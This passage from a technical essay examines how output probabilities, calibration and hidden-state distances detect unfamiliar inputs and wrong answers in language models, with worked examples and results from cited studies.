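Computing the ratio requires prompt logprobs from two models, one of them fitted to a reference set that someone has chosen. A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own documents already has both models, so the only extra work is a second pass over each input. Zhang and colleagues did most of their fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that takes little compute and trains only a small set of added parameters.

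A general-purpose chat model has no such reference set. It is meant to handle any input, so there is no narrower distribution to put in the denominator. The ratio detects inputs that are unusual for one application compared with language at large. It cannot show that an input was rare in the base model's own training data, because the base model is the standard of comparison. A high ratio also does not mean that the model will answer badly, since a fine-tuned law assistant may still be able to say who wrote *The Origin of Species*.

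An operator also has to choose a threshold for the ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the foreign explanation only if the base model describes foreign inputs well, and the spam results show that it can describe them very poorly. In practice an operator would set the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs held back from fine-tuning, and reset it after every change to either model. An operator who rents a model through an API can do this only if the provider returns the logprobs of the prompt for both versions.

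## What uncertainty about the answer shows

The distribution over answers, $p(y \mid x)$, looks like a more direct test of unfamiliarity than the probability of the input, because it reflects what the model can do with the input. The argument for using it has three steps:

1. An unfamiliar input leaves the model ignorant of the right answer.
2. Ignorance makes the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.
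3. A wide spread therefore reveals an unfamiliar input.

Versions of both premises appear in the research literature. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a review of uncertainty measures for language models, attributes a model's lack of knowledge to prompts outside its training distribution and to subjects its training barely covered. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) says the output distribution becomes more uniform when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a difficult question.

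Unfamiliarity and ignorance do not always occur together. The airline's chat system can read a date from a record in an unfamiliar layout, but it cannot answer a common question about tomorrow's flight. Even a perfect measure of ignorance would therefore detect only inputs beyond what the model knows or can do, not inputs that are rare in its training data or unusual for the application. And even if every unfamiliar input caused a wide spread, a wide spread could have other causes, so it would not show that the input was unfamiliar.

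### Uncertainty that is not ignorance

Suppose a user asks for a first name for a character in a story. If the model gives equal probability to a thousand names, the entropy is 6.9 nats, although the task is easy and familiar. If the user asks which of two obscure medieval brothers was older, the model may split its probability evenly between them. It has no useful information about the brothers, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats, a tenth as much.

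Uncertainty about the brothers is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, while uncertainty about the name is aleatoric, meaning it would remain even with full knowledge. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data or better modelling could reduce, with the caveat that the two kinds are difficult to separate completely.

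The labels don't fit language well. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the question does not identify the championship. But the user could remove this uncertainty by naming the championship. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ambiguous questions.

In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, aleatoric uncertainty also includes the spread from different wordings of the same answer, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin". If a model opens its reply with "Darwin" (probability 0.5), "Charles" (0.3) or "It" (0.2), the entropy of the first token is 1.03 nats even if every continuation names Darwin. The effect is stronger in summarisation and translation, where a good output can take many forms. One attempt to remove this effect is semantic entropy, which groups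 several sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

In principle, one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing several networks that fit the training data. Li and colleagues give the standard formula, which treats the network's parameters $\Theta$ as uncertain:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\bigr] + I(Y; \Theta)$$

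The left side is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The right side adds the average entropy of the individual networks, which counts as aleatoric, and the mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$, which measures how much the networks disagree and counts as epistemic. If two networks both give 0.5 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no", the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 0.99 to "yes" and the other gives 0.99 to "no", their average is still an even split, so the total is still 0.69 nats, but 0.64 of it is epistemic.

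A single network has only its own entropy, so even a complete set of its output probabilities would not show how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Using several networks can also mislead, because the formula counts any spread they share as aleatoric, even when they share it because they all lack the same fact.

Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated how uncertain its parameters were. As the training data grew, the estimate became less useful for detecting images of anything else. With enough examples, all plausible versions of the classifier assign the same class to an image, even if it belongs to none of the three.

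Goloburda and colleagues measured how much these other sources of uncertainty matter for language models. They started from questions with several correct answers and produced 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had several, and any of them was accepted. The third left out information that anyone would need to answer it, and the researchers counted only a request for clarification as correct. They applied 16 uncertainty measures to the answers of GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models.

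The main metric, the prediction–rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve when an operator discards up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain. It is 0 if the remaining answers are no better than after random discarding, and 1 if the uncertainty measure ranks the answers perfectly. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
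|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings. Where several answers are correct, they did worse because the model's probability can be split among those answers. If $N$ answers are equally good and a model gives each a probability of $1/N$, whichever one it writes has a surprisal of $\log N$. For four good answers this is 1.39, the same as for a blind guess among four candidates when only one is right.

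Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered with less uncertainty than they showed on ordinary questions they got wrong. The spread was therefore too narrow when nobody could have known the answer, although it was too wide when the model had many good options.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a signal of whether the question is ambiguous. But learning to produce that signal required questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

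### Confident default answers

Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities are more spread out when the input is unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data by varying amounts. The greater the difference, the closer the predictions came to a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data.

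The researchers traced the drift to the networks' later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals there, so the output depended more on the biases, which are fixed numbers the network adds regardless of the input. The researchers also found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network.

When a model falls back on its default prediction for unfamiliar input, the probabilities are spread out only if the default is. If ten labels are equally common in the training data, the default is an even split, which has the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. But if 95% of the emails in a spam filter's training data were legitimate, its default for a very strange email would be 95% confidence that the email is legitimate, with an entropy of only 0.20 nats.

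A chat model's default answer depends on its fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) in several ways and then asked it new questions of the same kinds. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it, so they assumed that unfamiliarity means ignorance and tested only how ignorance affects the answer.

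In one experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. When the target letters for unfamiliar training questions were evenly distributed, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each letter. When half the targets were B and half were C, the probabilities approached 50% each for B and C. The first distribution has an entropy of 1.39 nats and the second 0.69 nats, although the model had no more information about the answers in the second case.

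Fine-tuning can also make a model default to a single reply when a question is unfamiliar. On trivia questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but with the replies assigned to questions at random, did not show this pattern. The researchers counted replies and did not measure token probabilities, but a refusal that becomes routine will have low entropy. This is harmless because the user can read the refusal, but the model no longer spreads probability over several answers when it doesn't know.

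Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of target answers, had a similar effect. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, because a blind guess among four letters loses only 1.75 points on average. When abstaining lost no points, the model abstained on those questions instead.

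A default answer is more dangerous when it is hard to distinguish from something the model knows. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, gave each a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small language models on texts describing half of them. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$; otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors of wrong answers, including perplexity, entropy and a classifier that used the models' hidden states, worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as $\rho$ approached 0.9.

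For example, with 100 possible cities and a $\rho$ of 0.9, the surname points to the right city about 90% of the time, even for a person who appears nowhere in the training data. A well-calibrated model should therefore be about 90% confident about this new person, with an entropy of about 0.78 nats instead of the 4.61 of a uniform guess over all the cities. This confidence is justified on average, but it comes from the surname and doesn't show that the person is new. The model will also be confident about the roughly 10% of new people whose surname points to the wrong city.

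Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified regression model, that models which generalise well must be confident about new inputs that fit a strong correlation. A model that only memorised its training examples would be unsure about all other inputs, which would make it easy to monitor but useless for anything new.

The researchers tested existing language models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association from how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer share a Wikipedia article. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing on the questions with the strongest associations. Those questions may also differ from the others in other ways, so the experiment with invented people is better evidence of the cause.

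### Confident errors in copying

A model can also be confidently wrong about an input that closely resembles one it handles perfectly. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that such errors must exist for a wide class of models. In their example, the model has to copy a string of bits, so if it receives 01010 followed by a stop symbol, the correct output is 01010.

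Suppose that there is an endless string $\alpha$ whose opening the model can copy correctly at any length, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for any small number $\epsilon$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model copies $\alpha$ with near certainty, $\gamma$ and the log-perplexity of the string it gets wrong are both close to 0.

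The proof relies on an earlier continuity result by Pasten and colleagues, which implies that changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly changes the model's output probabilities. The string $\beta_N$ is the first $N$ bits of $\alpha$ with one bit flipped. Because the model's probabilities barely change, it still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the correct copy is under the model, and only the flipped bit is very unlikely. If the model gives the correct bit in a thousand-bit string a probability of 0.0001 at the flipped position and 0.9999 everywhere else, the log-perplexity is about 0.009 and the perplexity about 1.009.

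Averaging hides the error here, as it hides one misspelled word in a long document. But checking each token separately would not help someone who sees only the model's output. The model gave the wrong bit a probability of 0.9999, so neither its logprob nor the entropy at that position stands out. Only someone who already has the correct copy can see that the model gave the correct bit a probability of at most 0.0001.

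The proof assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models, in which each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. It also assumes that the model encodes positions in a "compact" way, a technical condition that Veličković and colleagues say most common schemes satisfy. For the main result, the model must always write its most probable token, but a further result covers random sampling if the chance of a random slip stays small over the whole string.

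The researchers tested the prediction by comparing a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google. As the strings grew longer, each model's output probabilities for the two strings became more alike, and so did the two log-perplexities. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes started a new line or ended its reply too early.

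The theorem shows that low average perplexity cannot guarantee a correct answer, but not that such failures are common or that they occur with prompts of ordinary length.

Another experiment in the paper used inputs clearly unlike the training data. The researchers trained a transformer for 5,000 steps to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, versions with lower log-perplexity were nearly always more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so versions with lower log-perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate version on these strings had one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest log-perplexities. The experiment compared versions of a model instead of inputs to one model, but it shows that a network can remain confident on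 strings eight times as long as any in its training.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this. Suppose that a model chooses between two options, always with the same confidence $c$, and that its accuracy is $a$. Its log-perplexity is then

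$$L = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

For a fixed accuracy, $L$ is lowest when $c = a$. At an accuracy of 0.7, $L$ is 0.61 for a confidence of 0.7 but 0.93 for a confidence of 0.95, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. Veličković and colleagues use the same formula to show that perplexity can be lower for a less accurate but more cautious model.

Post-training, the instruction tuning and preference alignment that turn a pretrained model into a chat model, can remove this pressure. Suppose the available information makes answer A 60% likely to be right and answer B 40%, and a correct answer earns one point. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% earns 0.52 points on average, while a model that always writes A earns 0.60. Training the model to earn more points therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit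 this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

In the best-known example, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was much worse after post-training. GPT-4 is now old, and other post-training procedures could have different effects.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help detect errors. If post-training turns a confidence of 60% into 90% and a confidence of 80% into 97%, both new figures are too high, but a detector that ranks answers uses only their order, which is unchanged. All five models in the 2026 tests by Goloburda and colleagues had been through post-training, and answer perplexity still had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.556 on questions with a single correct answer. Post-training therefore leaves much of the order intact.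 The ratio does not measure calibration, because it would be the same if every probability were too high but the order were unchanged.

### Answers written after hidden reasoning

Many newer systems write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they write the answer. The answer's logprobs then depend on that reasoning. If $r$ stands for a possible chain, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all chains:

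$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

The logprobs of the answer tokens add up to $\log p(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains conclude that a treaty dates from 1648 and 40% that it dates from 1659. Once a chain has reached a conclusion, the model only has to repeat it, and it might do so with a probability of 0.99 whichever date it is, even though many other attempts would give the other date. The entropy over dates is about 0.67 nats before the reasoning starts and about 0.06 after it ends.

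The uncertainty has moved to the earlier tokens, where the model settled on one line of reasoning. Someone could recover part of it by reading the logprobs of the reasoning or by sampling several complete attempts and comparing the answers. The same shift can happen with visible reasoning, or with any reply that explains before it answers. The shift is smaller if the reasoning ends undecided, because some of the uncertainty then remains at the answer token.

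Goloburda and colleagues left reasoning models out of their tests, partly because chains of reasoning can diverge and errors can build up from one step to the next. Their figures therefore apply only to models that answer directly.

### How well output probabilities detect wrong answers

Despite these problems, output probabilities carry information about errors. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested the Calibrated Entropy Score, a detector meant to catch hallucinations, which are fluent answers with false content. It needs only one answer and the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.

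The method begins with a reference set of entropies from the tokens of earlier answers, preferably ones that a judge has found correct. For any value $h$, let $F_0(h)$ be the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most $h$. The score of a new answer combines its mean token entropy $\bar h$ with its highest token entropy $h_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\, F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose an answer has token entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. The mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 2.0. If 85% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.6 and 98% have an entropy of at most 2.0, the score is about 0.91. The score includes the maximum to catch answers in which the model was unsure only about one crucial word, such as a name.

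The researchers ran ten models on eight question-answering benchmarks, with 500 answers per model on each benchmark. Another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged which answers were wrong. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones. For two of the models, the table compares ordinary perplexity with the version of the score that needs no judged answers.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B: CES | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | GPT-4o-mini: CES | GPT-4o-mini: perplexity |
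|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.698 | 0.690 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
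| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.622 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, so the signal is real, but most are between 0.6 and 0.75. The new score beats perplexity in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but never by more than 0.021, and the reported margins of error are at least that large. Villani and colleagues computed the AUROCs on the same answers they had used to build the reference set, so the figures might be somewhat lower on new answers.

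Detection is hard because right and wrong answers have similar token entropies. The distributions were measurably different in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the averages typically differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The score is also weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model wrote with full confidence. Still, its overall ranking was statistically indistinguishable from that of several methods that generate many answers to each question and require far more computation.

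These AUROCs measure how well a method detects wrong answers, and they would be a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model gets 10% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, and a detector flags every wrong answer and nothing else. Its AUROC for wrong answers is 1.0. But it flags only 20% of unfamiliar inputs, along with 10% of familiar ones, so its AUROC for unfamiliar inputs is only 0.55, counting ties as half. An operator could use this detector to prevent errors, but would learn very little from it about whether users have started sending a new kind of request.

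Li and colleagues directly tested output confidence as a detector of unfamiliar text. They used a BART language model that others had trained on MNLI's sentence pairs, 96% of which it labelled correctly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs as familiar, measures of the model's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. A random score would have accepted 95% of each. SNLI poses the same task as MNLI, so high confidence on its pairs may have been justified. Confidence worked better in Arora, Huang and He's tests on texts from held-out classes, which fitted none of the classifier's available labels.

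## Unfamiliarity measured from hidden states

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a hidden state for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last step of the network turns the final hidden state into logits. Perplexity and entropy each reduce the logits to one number per token, so very different hidden states can have the same perplexity and entropy.

Suppose a toy model chooses between "yes" and "no" and has a hidden state of two numbers, of which only the first affects the logits. The states (3, 0) and (3, 40) then produce identical probabilities. If the second number stayed between −1 and 1 on every training text, the state (3, 40) is very unusual, but the probabilities don't show this. A real model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its hidden state, so the complete list of logits is usually enough to reconstruct the final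 hidden state. A score that reduces this list to a single number loses that information.

### Distance from a reference set

One way to use the vectors is to measure how far a new one lies from those of a reference set. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $z$ is

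$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

(Strictly, this is the square of the distance.) Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. For example, suppose the reference vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with means of 0 and variances of 9 and 1. In ordinary distance, the vector (6, 0) is three times as far from the mean as (0, 2). But both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 ($6^2/9$ and $2^2/1$), so they are equally unusual.

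If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, half the Mahalanobis distance equals the negative log-density of the vector, up to a constant. The measure is therefore a density method, like perplexity, but it scores the vector instead of the words. It has a similar weakness, because a vector can be improbable without coming from a foreign source.

The remedy resembles the likelihood ratio. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to a broad collection of background text, and subtracted the distance from it:

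$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

This is the relative Mahalanobis distance, and a positive value suggests foreign input. Suppose the background in the example has a mean of (0, 4) and variances of 9 and 16. The vector (6, 0) then has a background distance of $4 + 1 = 5$, so its relative distance is $4 - 5 = -1$. The vector (0, 2) has a background distance of only 0.25, so its relative distance is 3.75. The first vector is unusual in a direction in which text in general varies as much as the reference set does, while the second is closer to general text than to the reference set.

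### A summariser trained on BBC articles

Ren and colleagues tested both distances on PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they had fine-tuned on BBC news articles with short summaries. PEGASUS has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states over the input tokens to get an input vector, and the decoder's over the output tokens to get an output vector. They used 10,000 BBC examples as the reference set and 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of web pages, as the background. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the BBC vectors from the C4 vectors.

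The table gives the AUROC for telling other documents from BBC articles.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail (news) | Newsroom (news) | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Casual chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
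| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity worked fairly well on chats and Reddit stories, which look nothing like news. On CNN/DailyMail articles it scored 0.424, worse than guessing, because the model's summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The relative distance on outputs scored 0.958 on the same articles. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, a substitute for training several networks that takes less computation, raised the perplexity score only to 0.497.

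The classifier had the highest AUROC on CNN/DailyMail, but it scored news from other publishers about the same as chats. The relative distance placed that news between the BBC articles and the chats, which is more useful to an operator who would accept some drift.

All these perplexities are measured on the output, because an encoder–decoder model does not assign a probability to its input. The experiment therefore compares hidden states with the model's confidence in its answer, and does not show how well prompt perplexity would have performed.

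PEGASUS often produced irrelevant boilerplate instead of summarizing the CNN/DailyMail articles. It wrote "All images are copyrighted" for a story about a man who fled police by jumping into a creek, and again for one about a man who had found a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible mark, and a score that combined perplexity with the relative distance ranked both among the worst summaries of that collection.

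### Translation and the legal texts

The same researchers trained a translation model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a public translation contest, and tested it on sentences from other sources. Output perplexity was often lower on these unfamiliar sentences than on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.343 on computer manuals and similar IT text, 0.359 on film subtitles and 0.363 on medical text. The relative distance on inputs had AUROCs of 0.959, 0.969 and 0.840 on the same three sources.

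On legal texts, every score Ren and colleagues tried fell between 0.259 and 0.511, so none did noticeably better than guessing. To look for the reason, they counted shared words and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal sentences also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other collection. Its translations of them scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences.

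An operator who only wanted a warning of bad translations would have lost nothing by missing the legal texts, but would have received needless alarms. The relative distance separated one set of news sentences from the familiar sentences with an AUROC of 0.798, although translations of the news sentences scored slightly better on BLEURT (and slightly worse on BLEU, an older measure).

### Perplexity still ranks familiar answers

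Detecting foreign input and predicting a bad answer require different scores. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's $\tau$. This is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the table, a positive value means that summaries scored as less suspicious tended to get higher ratings.

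| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | Casual chats | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With 100 summaries per collection, a value below about 0.13 could be chance, but the two scores clearly behave differently. Perplexity can be used to rank summaries of familiar articles by quality, but this works less and less as the input becomes stranger. The distance is nearly useless among BBC articles, which are all close to the reference set, and helps most on chats. Adding the two ranks ordered the whole mixture better than either score alone.

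Perplexity remained more useful in translation. With all collections taken together, its $\tau$ with BLEURT was 0.286, against 0.195 for the relative distance on inputs and 0.361 for the two combined. Hidden states therefore help find bad answers when added to output probabilities, but they are a poor replacement for them.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Like perplexity, a single vector averaged over a whole text can hide what is odd about its parts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. In every familiar text, one token's vector is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In every foreign text, one is near (−1, 1) and the other is near (1, −1). No foreign token resembles a familiar one, but every text's average is near (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't separate the two kinds of text.

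Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with weighted averages that emphasise particular tokens. It learns a number of directions $w_j$ from the reference texts. For each direction, a token with vector $z_s$ receives the weight

$$a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_r}}$$

so tokens that point along $w_j$ count for more, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much more. The distance of a text is then

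$$d^2 = \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_s a_{js}\, w_j^\top z_s - m_j\Bigr)^2$$

where $m_j$ is the same weighted average taken over all the tokens in the reference set. With $\beta = 0$, every token has equal weight, and with as many directions as coordinates the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

The two-token texts show the effect of the weights. With the direction (1, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the tokens in a familiar text have products of 2 and −2 with the direction and weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is about 1.93. The reference value $m_j$ is also about 1.93, so the distance is about 0. In a foreign text, both products are 0, so the weighted average is 0 and the distance is about 3.7.

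Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment with four of the five foreign collections. The mean AUROC from the output alone was 0.638 for perplexity, 0.793 for entropy, 0.860 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.964 for AP-OOD. With input vectors, AP-OOD reached 0.989. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, it also accepted 4.67% of the foreign inputs on average, compared with 27.84% for the best other method that learned only from the reference set.

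Detection was much harder in translation. AP-OOD's mean AUROC on outputs was 0.774, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences also accepted 70.37% of unfamiliar ones. Perplexity accepted 77.08%, and its mean AUROC of 0.723 was slightly above the Mahalanobis distance's 0.715. The researchers think perplexity did better on this task because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, so less of the model's uncertainty comes from choosing among acceptable outputs. Supplying 100,000 background sentences during training raised AP-OOD's AUROC to 0.875, but the detector still missed about half of the unfamiliar sentences.

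The two studies disagree about perplexity in translation. On the IT texts, Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.343, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.913. Reversing the score would only raise 0.343 to 0.657, so confusion over the score's direction cannot explain the gap. The two groups trained their models differently, one for two million steps and the other for 100,000. If such choices can move perplexity from worse than chance to excellent, neither figure reliably predicts how it will perform in another translation model.

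### From small models to chat models

PEGASUS and the translation models are small by current standards. Each learned one narrow task from a known dataset, which was an obvious choice for the reference set. Most chat models have only a decoder and answer all kinds of requests. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models but did not test it on them.

Hofmann and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters. They could use its training data, the Pile, as the reference set because it is public. This comes closer than the BBC experiment to testing whether an input is rare in the training data. Perplexity here means the perplexity of the input.

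| Foreign texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance on four of the five collections. AP-OOD had the best mean, but nearly all of its lead over perplexity came from 4chan posts and annual reports. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD also accepted 88% of the 4chan posts and perplexity accepted 73%, so perplexity did better on those posts by that measure. The BBC experiment, in which hidden states did much better than output perplexity, therefore does not show that they would beat prompt perplexity in a chat model.

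A model thousands of times larger raises further problems. Besides the secrecy and breadth of the training data, Hofmann and colleagues point out that training happens in several stages, so it is unclear which distribution should count as normal. A detector that does well on five chosen collections can also do badly on the many other kinds of input that nobody tested.

An operator that only wants to know whether an input is unusual for one application has an easier task. An airline that runs an open-weight model could record the hidden states of past requests and measure new requests against them. The covariance matrix has no inverse unless the reference vectors outnumber the coordinates, so with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the airline would need more than 4,096 past requests at a minimum. It would also have to redo these calculations after changing the model, because the new hidden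 states would not be comparable with the old ones.

### Typical inputs and harmful ones

In many dimensions, hardly any ordinary text lies near the mean of the reference set, yet a measure based on distance from the mean scores a vector exactly there as perfectly familiar. If reference vectors with 1,024 coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances average about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A distance of 0 is therefore extremely unusual, as a hundred heads in a row would be from a coin that only somewhat favours heads. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap around the mean in the vectors of 10,000 harmless prompts.

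T3 is a detector that compares a prompt's nearest neighbours with those of about 40,000 harmless prompts. It uses three embedding models, separate from the chat model, to turn text into vectors, so an outsider can use it without access to the chat model's hidden states. Because T3 doesn't use those hidden states, it cannot detect what the chat model does or does not know.

In these tests, harmful text counted as OOD. On six collections of toxic text, the better version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.963 to 0.994, while the relative Mahalanobis distance, applied to vectors from one embedding model, had 0.556 to 0.653. This comparison somewhat overstates how well T3 detects harm, because the harmless prompts came from collections of instructions and several of the toxic collections consist of tweets, so a detector of genre would also have done well. A dangerous request in ordinary language can be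 entirely typical as text, and on six collections of harmful requests and attacks, the same version of T3 ranged from 0.580 to 0.958, while the relative distance fell below 0.5 on all six.

### Wrong answers and the last layer

Some hidden-state detectors need no reference set. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each next-token prediction as a classification in which every token is a class. The last layer gives token $v$ the logit $w_v^\top z + b_v$, so the space of hidden states $z$ divides into regions, one for each token that can come out on top. One of their scores measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the leading token $\hat c$:

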